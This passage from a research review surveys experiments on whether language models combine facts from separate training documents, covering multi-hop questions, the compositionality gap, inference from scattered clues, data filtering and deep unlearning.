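This result shows that language models can combine facts from separate documents. Nadia was invented for the experiment, so no pretraining document connected her with Martin Odersky, and the fine-tuning data gave only her favourite language. The model could not have succeeded by ignoring Nadia and guessing a famous programmer, because its loss on the right answers was also well below its loss on shuffled ones. The experiment does not show whether the model combined the facts during fine-tuning or only when it answered.

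Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, repeated the test with 18 sets and 1,380 questions. Llama 3 8B answered 17% correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 11%. Shi treats these scores as a failure to be fixed, while Balesni's team treat 20% as proof that models can join facts across documents. The two views are compatible, since a model may have this ability and still fail most of the time.

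### Why the real fact works

Balesni's team was surprised that a model can use the creator of Scala as a second hop but not Hay's birthplace, and did not explain the contrast. In preliminary tests, they found that it did not come from differences in the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the use of paraphrases. The explanation cannot simply be that models store fine-tuned facts in an unusable form, because the model could use Nadia's favourite language, which was also a fine-tuned fact.

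This is probably because the pretraining text had already used the real fact in many combinations, as Zhang and colleagues' experiments with small models suggested. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested whether such combinations matter by training small transformers on invented symbols. They chose certain facts and removed every training question that used them as a second hop. The training data still included these facts on their own and in questions that used them as a first hop. After training, the model failed on new questions that needed the chosen facts as a second hop, while its performance on other questions did not change. The more often a fact had served as a second hop in training, the earlier the model could use it in new questions.

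This is also the kind of removal experiment that defines influence. The model could not answer the test questions without the removed questions in its training data, even though the removed questions did not contain the answers. If pretraining works similarly, Nadia's answer may depend on a page saying that Martin Odersky created the language behind Apache Spark, a data-processing program written mainly in Scala. That page uses Scala's creator as a second hop without naming Scala.

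Ye and colleagues suggest an explanation for why the first fact needs less practice. In their notation, the one-hop question about Nadia would be (Nadia, favourite language) and the two-hop question would be (Nadia, favourite language, creator). A transformer reads from left to right, so its hidden state after "favourite language" is the same for both questions. Learning to answer the one-hop question therefore shapes the hidden state from which the second hop starts. A fact in the second position has no such overlap. The argument applies only loosely to English, where "the creator of" usually comes before "Nadia's favourite language".

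Even with this overlap, facts seen only in isolation did not always work as first hops. They worked when 80% of the facts had appeared in combinations, but not when only 50% or 30% had. They also failed when the training data left out the one-hop versions of the facts that appeared in combinations. A model seems to need many other facts both in isolation and in combinations before it can use one that it has seen only in isolation.

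Karmim's team argue that a model must see people in combined text before it can answer two-hop questions about them, but these results suggest a narrower conclusion. Everyone in the team's unexposed group had friends and enemies from the same group, so neither the first fact nor the second had ever appeared in combined text. The team did not test an unexposed person with an exposed friend. Ye's results suggest that a model might answer questions about such a person. Nadia, a similar case, had appeared in no combined text, yet the model could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language. A model may need to see the second fact in combined text, but it doesn't always need to see the first fact there.

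Even for the second fact, training on combinations is not always necessary. Feng and colleagues found that a pretrained model could make some use of a newly taught fact as a second hop, although no text had combined that fact with another. Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers of a small model extra training on isolated facts, presented as pairs of hidden states instead of words. This greatly improved the model's use of those facts as second hops, without any new two-hop examples. Combinations are probably just the usual way ordinary training produces the same result.

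Models may succeed with real facts because the pretraining data already combines those facts with others. Researchers could test this by counting how often each fact serves as the second hop in an open pretraining corpus, then checking whether the counts predict which of Balesni's questions a model gets right.

Practice with the real fact can't be the whole story, because models still failed about 80% of the mixed questions. Shi traced part of this to the mismatch that Balesni's team had suspected, between the form in which fine-tuning stores the bridge and the form that the second hop needs. To correct it, Shi added a term to the training loss:

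L(read) = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².

Here h is the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "Nadia's favourite programming language", and e is the original model's hidden state at the same layer for the word "Scala" in a neutral sentence. The term is zero when h and e are identical. Another term kept the model's representations of other people from changing.

With these terms, accuracy rose from 17% to 49% for Llama and from 11% to 41% for Qwen, although the training included no two-hop questions. When Shi named the real entity in the question, so that only the second hop remained, the models scored 67% and 66%. The two loss terms that Balesni's team had tried reached at most 22% in the same test. Shi also compared targets for the hidden state on a set of edited facts, such as a person's new country of citizenship, and kept the rest of the method the same. Moving the hidden state towards that of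 a model reading the new entity gave 62% to 71% accuracy, depending on the model. Moving it towards the vectors that models use to output or input the word gave 22% to 27%.

This is strong evidence that the form of the bridge matters. But the second fact was always one the model had already learned in pretraining. The same remedy might not help with Russ and Hay, where the model has never used Hay's birthplace as a second hop in training.

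### Chains of three and four facts

Models need many more training questions as the chains of facts grow longer. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025), small models learned facts about 500 invented people, connected by 20 relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training data included every fact and a sample of the possible questions, and the test used new questions about the same facts. With 20,000 two-hop questions in training, a model answered 99.9% of new ones correctly. Three-hop questions required ten times as many, or 200,000, to reach 94.6% accuracy. Four-hop questions required 2 million, and with half that number accuracy was only 6.3%.

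Longer chains need more training questions mainly because relations can be combined in more ways. With 20 relations, a chain of k hops can follow 20ᵏ different sequences of relations from each starting person, which is 400 for two hops, 8,000 for three and 160,000 for four. Yao and colleagues tested this explanation by allowing only one relation at each of the first two steps of a four-hop question. The model still had to join four facts, but it could learn to do so from the original 20,000 questions.

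The models did not need to see most of the combinations. They trained on 2 million of the 16 million possible four-hop questions (an eighth) and 20,000 of the 40,000 possible two-hop questions (half). These shares are rough estimates of what the models needed, because the researchers tried only a few training set sizes and did not look for the smallest number of two-hop questions that would work.

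Models needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million when they learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop ones. Mixing the same easier questions in from the start helped only slightly. Tests of the network suggested that models trained in stages built the early lookups first and added later ones on top. An example's influence therefore depends on what the model has already learned, as it did with the "dax" and "wug" facts that Feng's team invented.

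Longer chains also need more layers if the model retrieves the entities one after another. Yao's team proved a lower bound on the number of layers L for the hardest sets of relations, assuming that the model's pattern of attention does not depend on the person in the question:

L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where p is the number of bits of precision, d is the size of the hidden state and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The bound grows in proportion to k, but it is far too weak to limit these models in practice. With 16-bit precision, a hidden state of 768 numbers and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The experimental evidence is more informative: in the four-hop model, altering the first bridge mattered most in the first layer, and altering later ones mattered in deeper layers.

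### Model size and fine-tuning

These experiments can't settle whether larger models need less help to join facts. Karmim's team found that two-hop accuracy for unexposed people stayed at 1% as the model grew from 124 million to 774 million weights, but all of these models are tiny by current standards. In Shi's tests on edited facts, ordinary fine-tuning gave 30% for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and 38% for one with 14 billion, a modest gain from a single comparison.

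GPT-4o was the most capable model in the test with separate documents, and it too performed at chance. But the researchers trained it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and it did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini even with a chain of thought. They suspect the service may be less effective at teaching new facts to GPT-4o. They ran the tests with shared documents and with real second facts only on small open models, so they didn't test GPT-4o in the conditions where joining succeeded. None of these experiments used a leading model from 2026.

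The fine-tuning data may also have contained too few combinations of facts. Balesni's team included 450 combinations for 1,386 one-hop facts, or about one for every three facts. Wang and colleagues trained small models with nearly seven combinations per fact, and more combinations made the models learn to join facts sooner. Balesni's team acknowledge this limitation, but point out that nobody knows whether ordinary pretraining text contains enough combinations by that standard.

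More extensive fine-tuning can create a different problem. When Karmim's team updated all the weights on two-hop questions, the model answered 99% of those about the exposed group correctly, but its accuracy on one-hop questions about the unexposed group fell to 1%. It would then have failed a two-hop test on the unexposed group even if it could join facts, because it could no longer recall the facts themselves. Experiments of this kind have to check recall again after the final round of training.

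Both kinds of experiment also use much simpler text than a real corpus. Balesni's team used documents a few sentences long, and Karmim's team trained models that processed at most 512 tokens at once. A real biography may mention a marriage on one page and the spouse's birthplace several pages later, without stating the connection. Karmim's team leave open whether facts that occur together naturally in long texts could have the same effect as sentences that combine them explicitly.

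## Combining real-world facts, and ruling out remembered answers

Experiments with invented facts show that a model can combine knowledge from separate documents, but they can't show how often models do this with facts learned in ordinary pretraining. Most of the answers people want to trace depend on those pretraining facts. Questions about real people, places and works can measure how often models combine them, provided the answers weren't stated in the training data.

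### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced the usual measure in 2022. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge, and the models consistently missed some of them despite answering both one-hop parts correctly. Karmim and colleagues note that this compositionality gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion weights. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, report it as the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong, out of those for which it knows both facts:

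gap = 1 − (questions with both facts and the joined answer correct) / (questions with both facts correct).

Suppose a model takes a test of 200 two-hop questions. It answers both one-hop parts correctly for 120 of them, and answers the two-hop question correctly for 72 of those 120. The gap is 1 − 72/120, or 40%. If the model also gets 10 of the other 80 questions right, its overall accuracy is 82/200, or 41%, but the gap stays the same. Those ten answers are suspicious because the model got at least one of the one-hop parts wrong.

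Khandelwal and Pavlick tested newer models on 18 tasks. Each prompt showed ten solved examples and then a new case. In one task, the model was given a book title and had to answer with the author's birth year. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, by John Boyne, the right answer is 1971. Other tasks involved arithmetic or translation. The gap for a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the task. The tasks where the model most often knew both steps were not the tasks where it most often got the combined answer right.

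Larger models did better, up to a point. On four of the tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion weights) to 39% for the largest (405 billion). But the version of the largest model trained to follow instructions did no better than the 70-billion-weight model. Only two of the four tasks were about facts in the usual sense, so these percentages reflect combining steps in general more than combining knowledge from documents.

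The gap can also make models look worse at joining facts than they are. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that it counts unstable recall of the facts as well as failures to join them. Suppose a model recalls any given fact 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, and always joins the facts it recalls. After answering both parts of a question correctly, it will recall both facts again only 81% of the time. The measured gap would be 19%, even though the model never failed to join facts it had recalled.

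Asking each one-hop question several times, in different words, would reduce this error but leave fewer questions to test. When *Composition Collapse* filtered its questions by each model's knowledge, base models (models with no training after pretraining) had fewer than five usable questions at every chain length. Its questions concern dates and the order of events, so results may differ for other subjects. The paper still concludes that stable knowledge of the separate facts does not guarantee that a model can combine them.

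### Remembered and guessed answers

Remembered answers distort the gap in the other direction. Balesni and colleagues use the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model could answer "Yoko Ono" by identifying John Lennon and then recalling his wife. It could also have learned a direct link between the song and Ono from pages that mention her as one of its producers. The test counts the answer as correct either way.

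A model can also guess correctly without having read the answer. In one of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, the model sees the name of a national park and has to give the capital of the country it is in. A model that guessed "Washington, D.C." for every park with an English name would be right about Mount Rainier National Park. In another task, the model sees the name of a product and has to give the city where its maker has its headquarters. For the Toyota Alphard, the answer is the city of Toyota, so the model only has to copy a word from the question.

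Llama 3 sometimes answered correctly without showing internal signs of two lookups. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, Khandelwal and Pavlick usually found no trace of the director in its hidden states. But when it translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite usually appeared there first. This difference suggests that models can answer two questions of the same logical form in different ways, and probably from different kinds of training document, though a missing trace doesn't prove that the model remembered the answer.

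The most direct control is to search the training data. For each question, researchers look for documents that contain both the entity named in the question and the answer, and they discard the question if they find any. For the question about "Imagine", they would search for the song's title together with "Yoko Ono". They can keep the question if documents name only the song and Lennon, or only Lennon and Ono, because the model has to learn each of those facts from somewhere. They also have to remove questions that a model could guess because the answer is a common one or can be inferred from a name.

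According to Balesni's team, earlier tests with such controls suggest that remembering explains much, but not all, of the success on real facts. They add that filtering documents on the scale of a pretraining corpus is too difficult to allow firm conclusions. How often models use the bridge also varies widely with the kind of question, as Yang and colleagues found with LLaMA 2.

Doubt remains partly because developers of the leading models do not disclose their training data. Karmim's team argue that, without this data, nobody can diagnose the cause of the gap in those models. Researchers can search public collections of web text instead, but finding no match there doesn't show that a private corpus contains none. A search of even the full corpus for "Yoko Ono" would miss a page that only calls her "Lennon's widow" or writes her name in Japanese.

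A very strict search removes most questions about famous people and works, because they appear together on many pages, often for unrelated reasons. The remaining questions concern more obscure entities. A model may recall facts about these entities less reliably, and may have been trained on fewer examples that combine them with other facts. A low score on the filtered questions could therefore reflect this obscurity as well as the removal of questions the model could answer from memory. Comparing them with unfiltered questions about equally obscure entities would help to separate the two effects.

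Evans takes a simpler approach and looks for questions that nobody is likely to have answered in writing. He thinks the question about the Nobel laureate in the year Taylor Swift was born is probably one. This approach works even when the training data is secret, but it depends on a judgement about what people have written, and it becomes less reliable once a question has been published and discussed. It is more convincing for long, contrived chains than for ordinary two-hop questions.

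### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compares knowledge in a model's weights with knowledge in its prompt. It tests 15 open models, with written reasoning switched off, on questions of one to six hops. A two-hop example is "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" To build the questions, the researchers took 30 kinds of single-answer relation from Wikidata, such as director, founder and birth year. They followed random paths from popular entities through these relations and kept 200 chains of each length.

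They discarded a chain if Wikidata directly linked any two entities that were not neighbours in it, or if one entity appeared in the name of an earlier one. The second rule would exclude the Toyota example. For the memory test, they kept a chain only if the model correctly answered every one-hop question in it. For the prompt test, they wrote the chain's facts into the prompt but gave every entity an invented name, so that the model couldn't rely on memory. They also added 16 decoy chains that used the same relations.

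Detkov and colleagues show results for three of the models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. With the facts in the prompt, all three answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of three-hop questions. When they had to rely on memory, they correctly answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of four-hop ones. So these models could easily follow a short chain of facts in the prompt, but often failed when they had to retrieve the same kinds of fact from their weights.

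Unstable recall can't explain the low scores on longer chains. If a model joined facts perfectly and failed only because it sometimes forgot one, a score of 12% on four-hop questions would mean that it recalled each fact 59% of the time (0.59⁴ ≈ 0.12). That is implausibly low for facts the model had just stated correctly. The scores also fall faster than they would if every join were equally difficult. A two-hop question has one join and a four-hop question has three. A model that succeeds at 64% of single joins should therefore answer about 26% of four-hop questions (0.64³), but none of the three models answered more than 12%.

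The two-hop scores probably overstate how often models join facts, because the filter checks for links in Wikidata and not in the text of the training data. A film review could mention that Steven Spielberg, the director of *Jaws*, was born in 1946, even if Wikidata does not link the film to that year. Answers remembered from such text should become rarer as chains grow longer, which may be another reason the scores fall so quickly.

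Some chains are hard even when the facts are in the prompt. When the prompt gave the facts under invented names, the three models correctly answered between 4% and 29% of six-hop questions. Choosing at random among the endpoints of the 17 chains would give the right answer about 6% of the time.

The researchers also gave the models lists of connections among 50 to 60 randomly labelled points. The models could name a direct neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. This task is probably harder than the Wikidata questions because the prompt doesn't specify which connection to follow, and the model has to rule out points that are also direct neighbours.

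Detkov's team then put the facts in the prompt under their real names, so the models could use both the prompt and their memory. At six hops, accuracy rose to between 36% and 71%, compared with 2% to 6% from memory alone. The experiment doesn't show how memory helped. The models may have recognised some of the facts, which would make the chain easier to follow, or remembered links between entities further apart in the chain. Either way, an answer can depend on training data even when the prompt contains every fact needed.

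### The strongest models without written reasoning

The models that Detkov and colleagues tested are all open, and closed models have improved quickly. Evans considers AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's blog posts on multi-hop reasoning a notable update on the earlier research, and recommends reading them first. An even larger change came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 questions and put each one at least 20 times to both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For most of the questions, Subramani instructed the models to give the final answer as their first token, and OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning tokens for either model.

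Four of the questions form a series. Each asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the person a city's airport is named after, and each question identifies that city less directly than the one before.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
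| The national capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but with the river described as the longest one through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

It is very unlikely that any document states the answer to the longer versions, so Astra must have done at least some of the joining itself. It may still have skipped steps, since a single page about Belgrade's airport, for example, connects the city with the inventor. The 20% in the last row is also weak evidence, because most surnames have between four and nine letters and a guess would be right perhaps one time in six. But Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the fall to 20% was probably caused by the extra step and not by a lack of knowledge.

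Subramani estimates that Astra can handle chains of about four or five hops that include somewhat rare facts, compared with two or three for Sol. The estimate is informal, since Subramani wrote the questions without a systematic plan, calculated no margins of error, and warns that the hop counts in the charts may be off by one. But Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question, and the differences in the table are far too large to be due to chance. Astra's results also look much better than those of the open models in *ImplicitHop*, though the two tests used different questions and only *ImplicitHop* checked that the model knew every fact.

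Astra's design may explain part of the improvement. Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer, like the small models that Zhang's team trained on invented facts, and suggests that looping gives it several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* found a similar jump on a larger set of questions. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 63% on 1,000 "n-hop lookup" questions and Astra scored 100%, including on chains of ten hops. If the prompt supplied the facts, as the word "lookup" suggests, this result measures the ability to follow a chain, not to recall its links from memory. Subramani's questions, which supplied no facts, would then be the better guide to how Astra combines knowledge from its training documents. On those questions, Astra still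 fails on chains much shorter than ten hops.

### Answers with written steps

Most of these difficulties shrink when a model can write before it answers. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared models that reason in writing with others of the same generation that do not. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from the same company. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% without written reasoning and 31% with it. The models differ in other ways too, so written reasoning may not account for the whole improvement.

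Writing puts the bridge into the text, and it also gives the model more computation before it has to answer. The tests of Astra's time horizon isolated this second effect by adding filler to the prompt, the numbers from 1 to 500, which contained no information about the problems. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%. Extra computation is therefore useful even when the model writes down no intermediate result.

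A correct answer is much weaker evidence that a model combined facts internally if the model wrote out its steps. To write "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono", a model only needs to recall two facts separately.

The answer can still depend on several training documents. The model had to learn from some pages that Lennon performed the song and from others that he married Ono, and it couldn't complete the written chain without both groups. These documents are easier to trace than those behind an immediate answer. Once Lennon's name is in the text, the model retrieves the second fact as it would if someone asked directly about his wife, so an influence score for that direct question should be a better guide to what shaped the final answer than it would be for an immediate answer.

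But a model's answer may not come from the steps it writes. A model trained on many pages about "Imagine" may link the song directly to Ono and still write Lennon's name as a step. An investigator can test this by replacing Lennon in the written step with another married singer and letting the model continue. If it still answers "Yoko Ono", the pages that mention her with the song may matter more than the pages about Lennon's marriage.

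## Conclusions that no document states, and what deletion leaves behind

A two-hop answer depends on two facts, and an investigator can usually find a document stating each one. Models can also draw conclusions from hundreds or thousands of documents that each contain only a weak clue, which Evans counts as an inductive form of out-of-context reasoning. Deleting every statement of a fact may therefore not stop a model from learning it, because the clues can remain.

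### A city described only by distances

The best-known test comes from *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with meaningless ones, so that Paris became "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 5,045 statements about each city, which gave its distance or compass direction from a known city. One statement gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, since a statement that City 50337 is close to Versailles would have given away the answer. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures from its pretraining.

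They then asked the model which city City 50337 was, with no distances in the prompt and no chain of thought. Across ten fine-tuned copies and all five places, it named the right city 56% of the time. When they asked which food was common there and offered dishes from neighbouring countries as alternatives, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57%. The food question takes two hops, the first of which is inferring the city from thousands of documents.

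Several distances together can identify a city even when none of them can alone. Suppose a hidden city is about 5,400 km from Singapore, 11,200 km from Nairobi and 8,900 km from Los Angeles, and each figure may be off by up to 300 km. The table gives the true distances for four candidates.

| Candidate | From Singapore | From Nairobi | From Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 5,300 km | 11,300 km | 8,800 km |
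| Adelaide | 5,400 km | 11,000 km | 13,200 km |
| Muscat | 5,500 km | 3,600 km | 13,600 km |
| London | 10,800 km | 6,800 km | 8,800 km |

The distance from Singapore fits every candidate except London. The distance from Nairobi rules out Muscat but not Adelaide. An exact distance places the unknown city on a circle around the known one, and two such circles usually cross at two points. Singapore and Nairobi are both near the equator, so the two points are about equally far north and south of it, one near Tokyo and the other near Adelaide. The distance from Los Angeles fits Tokyo and London, so only Tokyo fits all three distances.

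With noisy clues, the evidence builds up gradually. If the errors in the documents are independent, the odds between two candidates a and b are

log odds(a : b) = log prior odds + Σᵢ log [p(dᵢ | a) / p(dᵢ | b)],

where dᵢ is the clue in document i. Each term can be tiny while the sum is decisive. Another of the tasks in *Connecting the Dots* used coins that land heads with a probability of 0.7 or 0.8, and the model trained on individual flips. One head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by only 8/7, and one tail multiplies them by 2/3. The researchers calculated that telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

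No single passage is therefore the source of the conclusion. The conclusion barely changes if one flip is removed, but it has no basis if all of them are. Searching for supporting text also fails, because no document states how biased the coin is, just as no document about City 50337 names Paris.

### Five tasks and their controls

Treutlein and colleagues tested five kinds of hidden structure. The results below are for GPT-3.5.

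| Task | Content of a training example | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distance or direction from a known city | The city | Right city named 56% of the time |
| Coins | Flips of a named coin | The coin's bias | Low accuracy, but the model's probabilities separated 0.7 from 0.8 in 22 of 24 fine-tuned copies |
| Functions | An input and output of a named function | The function's definition | Good on most simple functions, worse on more complex ones |
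| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use | Poor, though above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden zeros and ones is odd or even | The value of each variable | 80% probability on the right values |

A model might often say "Paris" simply because Paris is famous. To account for this, the researchers measured how often it gave the same answer when they asked about a different code name, and used that rate for most of their baselines. They also tried putting up to 200 training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. With these prompts and no chain of thought, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on locations, coins and parity. This suggests that the fine-tuned model had worked out the city during training, rather than recalling distances and combining them when asked. The comparison isn't quite fair,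 because fine-tuning used 5,045 examples, but going from 10 examples to 200 in the prompt had hardly helped.

The inferences were unreliable. When the model had to apply one inferred function to the output of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, even though it had been trained on such combinations of other functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. The fine-tuning data was almost all clues, whereas clues in a pretraining corpus are scattered among a vast amount of irrelevant text.

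*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) later examined what a model stores after this kind of training. It kept the model's weights fixed and trained a single vector, which it added to the hidden state wherever a code name appeared. This was enough to produce similar inferences about locations and functions. If ordinary fine-tuning works the same way, it merges thousands of distances into one direction that represents Paris, and no separate part of that direction stores the distance from Sydney. This would also fit Evans's suggestion that some of the reasoning happens during training, as the model finds a compact way to store its data.

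Some clues affect how much a model learns from other documents. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews experiments in which models were trained on examples that agreed with reliable sources and contradicted unreliable ones. The models then learned more from the reliable sources. A document can therefore gain influence because unrelated documents confirmed what its source had stated elsewhere.

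### Order, equality and inclusion

Relations such as "smaller than" allow a more controlled test, because logic determines every answer. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), the researchers taught Llama 3 8B roughly ten new symbols by training only the vectors that represent them. When they first trained it only on true statements about neighbours, such as v1 < v2 and v2 < v3, the model just learned to say yes. It answered at least 97% of questions about more distant pairs correctly when the two symbols were in the right order, but only 1% when they were in the wrong order.

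With negative statements added, such as that v5 is not smaller than v2, accuracy was 61% for symbols two steps apart and 90% for symbols nine steps apart. A model that followed the chain one link at a time should do worse on longer chains, as models do on multi-hop questions about real facts. The trained vectors were in order, much like the model's vectors for ordinary numbers, which may explain the result. The model could then compare two positions without following the links between them, and distant positions are easier to compare. However, some of the negative statements also concerned distant pairs, so the answers about such pairs may have needed less deduction than the number of steps implies.

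The other relations gave weaker results. For equality, where guessing would give 50%, accuracy fell from 57% at two steps to 45% at four. For inclusion (one set lying inside another), it stayed between 63% and 68%. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in the version published in November 2025, concludes that the core of the reasoning happens during training. On this account, the statement v4 < v5 helps the model place both symbols in the order, and so contributes to an answer about v2 and v8 though it mentions neither.

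### False conclusions from correct documents

The same process can produce errors. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five models on facts about invented people. One set paired facts that are related in the real world, such as living in Paris and speaking French. Other sets paired facts arbitrarily, such as the country where someone lives and the programming language they use. The training data gave the first fact in each pair for everyone but the second for only a fifth of the people. The models then had to predict the second fact for the rest.

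The models extended both real and arbitrary patterns. If Raul lives in Paris and the other Parisians in the data speak French, the model predicts that Raul speaks French. If those Parisians write code in Java, it predicts that Raul does too. Llama 3 8B gave the real pattern's answer an average rank of 0.00, where 0 is the best of ten options and guessing would average 4.5. For the arbitrary patterns, the average ranks were between 0.63 and 1.18. Four example people per pattern could be enough. However, Qwen 2 7B performed at chance when the data paired cities with the wrong languages, probably because those pairings contradicted its pretraining.

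To explain this, Huang's team analysed a very small transformer with one attention layer. Training such a model favours solutions in which a few shared directions account for most of the weight matrix. Storing "Paris goes with Java" once for everybody fits that preference better than storing a separate fact for each person, and the shared version also applies to Raul. This is true whether or not the connection makes sense. Whether the model draws the conclusion depends only on the share of people for whom the training data gives both facts.

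An engineer who searched for the source of the claim that Raul codes in Java would find no false sentence. The documents about Raul and the other Parisians could all be correct. Deleting the sentences about the others' programming languages might remove the error, but it would also remove several true facts.

### What a filter leaves for the model to infer

Filtering training data tests what a model can work out from the text that remains. Sindlinger and colleagues filtered Wikipedia by removing every sentence that mentioned both entities of a fact. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the entities if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. The original model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts under study right. A new model trained on the filtered text failed on 261 of those 660 but still got the other 60% or so right. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points,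 because the new model also got some facts right that the original had missed.

If a model still answers correctly after the sentences stating a fact are deleted, that does not prove it inferred the fact. The filter may have missed sentences that used unusual names for an entity, and the test had the model pick from a list of about 32 options on average. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that other facts may contain enough information for an educated guess. Knowledge can also come from another language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model that already had knowledge from English trained further on Persian text. It still answered many of the questions correctly in Persian after the Persian sentences containing both the subject and the object of a fact were removed, so the study removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject.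 *Rewriting History* (2025) similarly found that removing relevant documents consistently hindered learning but did not always prevent it.

Studies of grammar give better evidence that indirect clues contribute to what a model learns. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* set aside the sentences that directly illustrate a grammatical rule and ranked the others by estimated influence. Retraining without the top 60,000, which measures their joint effect, lowered accuracy more than retraining without 60,000 random sentences. This held for all 15 rules and all five models.

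Chess data can be filtered completely, because a program can examine every position. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models on games in which no player ever gives check, an attack on the king that the opponent must answer. They then showed the models the first check in new games. Among the legal replies, the models gave the top rank to the move actually played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. A second test used pairs of positions and the same two moves for both. One move was legal only in the first position, and the other only in the second. The largest model trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions for 78% of pairs, compared with 93% to 97% for models trained on ordinary games. A model that ignored the board would have scored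 zero.

The models therefore learned from ordinary games most of what makes a good reply to a check and part of what makes a legal one. They learned much less about the obligation to reply at all. In a related experiment, the researchers left the checks in the games but did not train a model to predict the replies. That model gave 48% of its probability to moves that would be legal only if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. Much of the indirect learning came from other positions where a careless move would expose the king. When the researchers stopped training on those positions too, the estimated contribution of the remaining data fell by 63%, compared with 19% or 33% when they left out random positions instead.

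A filter can work better against specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered a body of hazardous scientific knowledge out of pretraining data. The filtered models scored well below an unfiltered one on related questions, even after practice with the test format, and the paper attributes most of the difference to a real lack of knowledge. The two results are probably compatible, because every game of chess reflects the rule that protects the king, while everyday text may contain few traces of a specialised field.

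### Facts that remain deducible

Retraining a large model on filtered data is expensive, so developers also try to remove information from a finished model, which is called unlearning. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) asked how much they would have to remove before nobody could deduce the target fact from what is left. In one example, the target fact is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Even after it is deleted, someone could still deduce it if the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father.

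Let K be the set of facts the model knows, U the facts it has forgotten and R a set of logical rules. The unlearning is "deep" if the target k satisfies

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R),

where Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts by the rules. Forgetting either of the two facts about Xavier breaks this route to Wyatt. But there may be others, such as one through Wyatt's sister and her mother, and each route needs a cut. A deleted fact may also be deducible itself, in which case its own supporting facts need attention. Several different sets of deletions can therefore work, none of which can lose a member without failing.

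Wu's team built a family of 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. To delete a target fact fully, a model must also forget enough other facts that the target can't be deduced from the rest. For more than half of the facts, the team's search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts to remove, and deleting one target could require removing more than ten facts. They fine-tuned four models on the family and tried four unlearning methods on 55 targets. They measured recall, the share of the closest minimal set that the model had forgotten, and accuracy, the share of the facts outside that set that it still knew. No method reached 0.8 on both. The best result came from gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the target text less probable. When recall reached 0.8 in Llama 2 7B, accuracy was 0.77, so the model had lost nearly a quarter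 of the facts outside the set.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which related facts to delete so that a model can't be used to infer the fact being removed. For example, a model from which the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings has been deleted may still contain the facts that Arthur is the father of both and Molly is the mother of both. The method searches for such routes to the deleted fact, including ones through entities that appear in the model's hidden states but not in its replies. It then calculates a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total model confidence whose deletion breaks every route found. Deleting Ron's links to both parents would be enough in this example, but the model could then no longer identify his parents. The method also doesn't block routes that its search misses.

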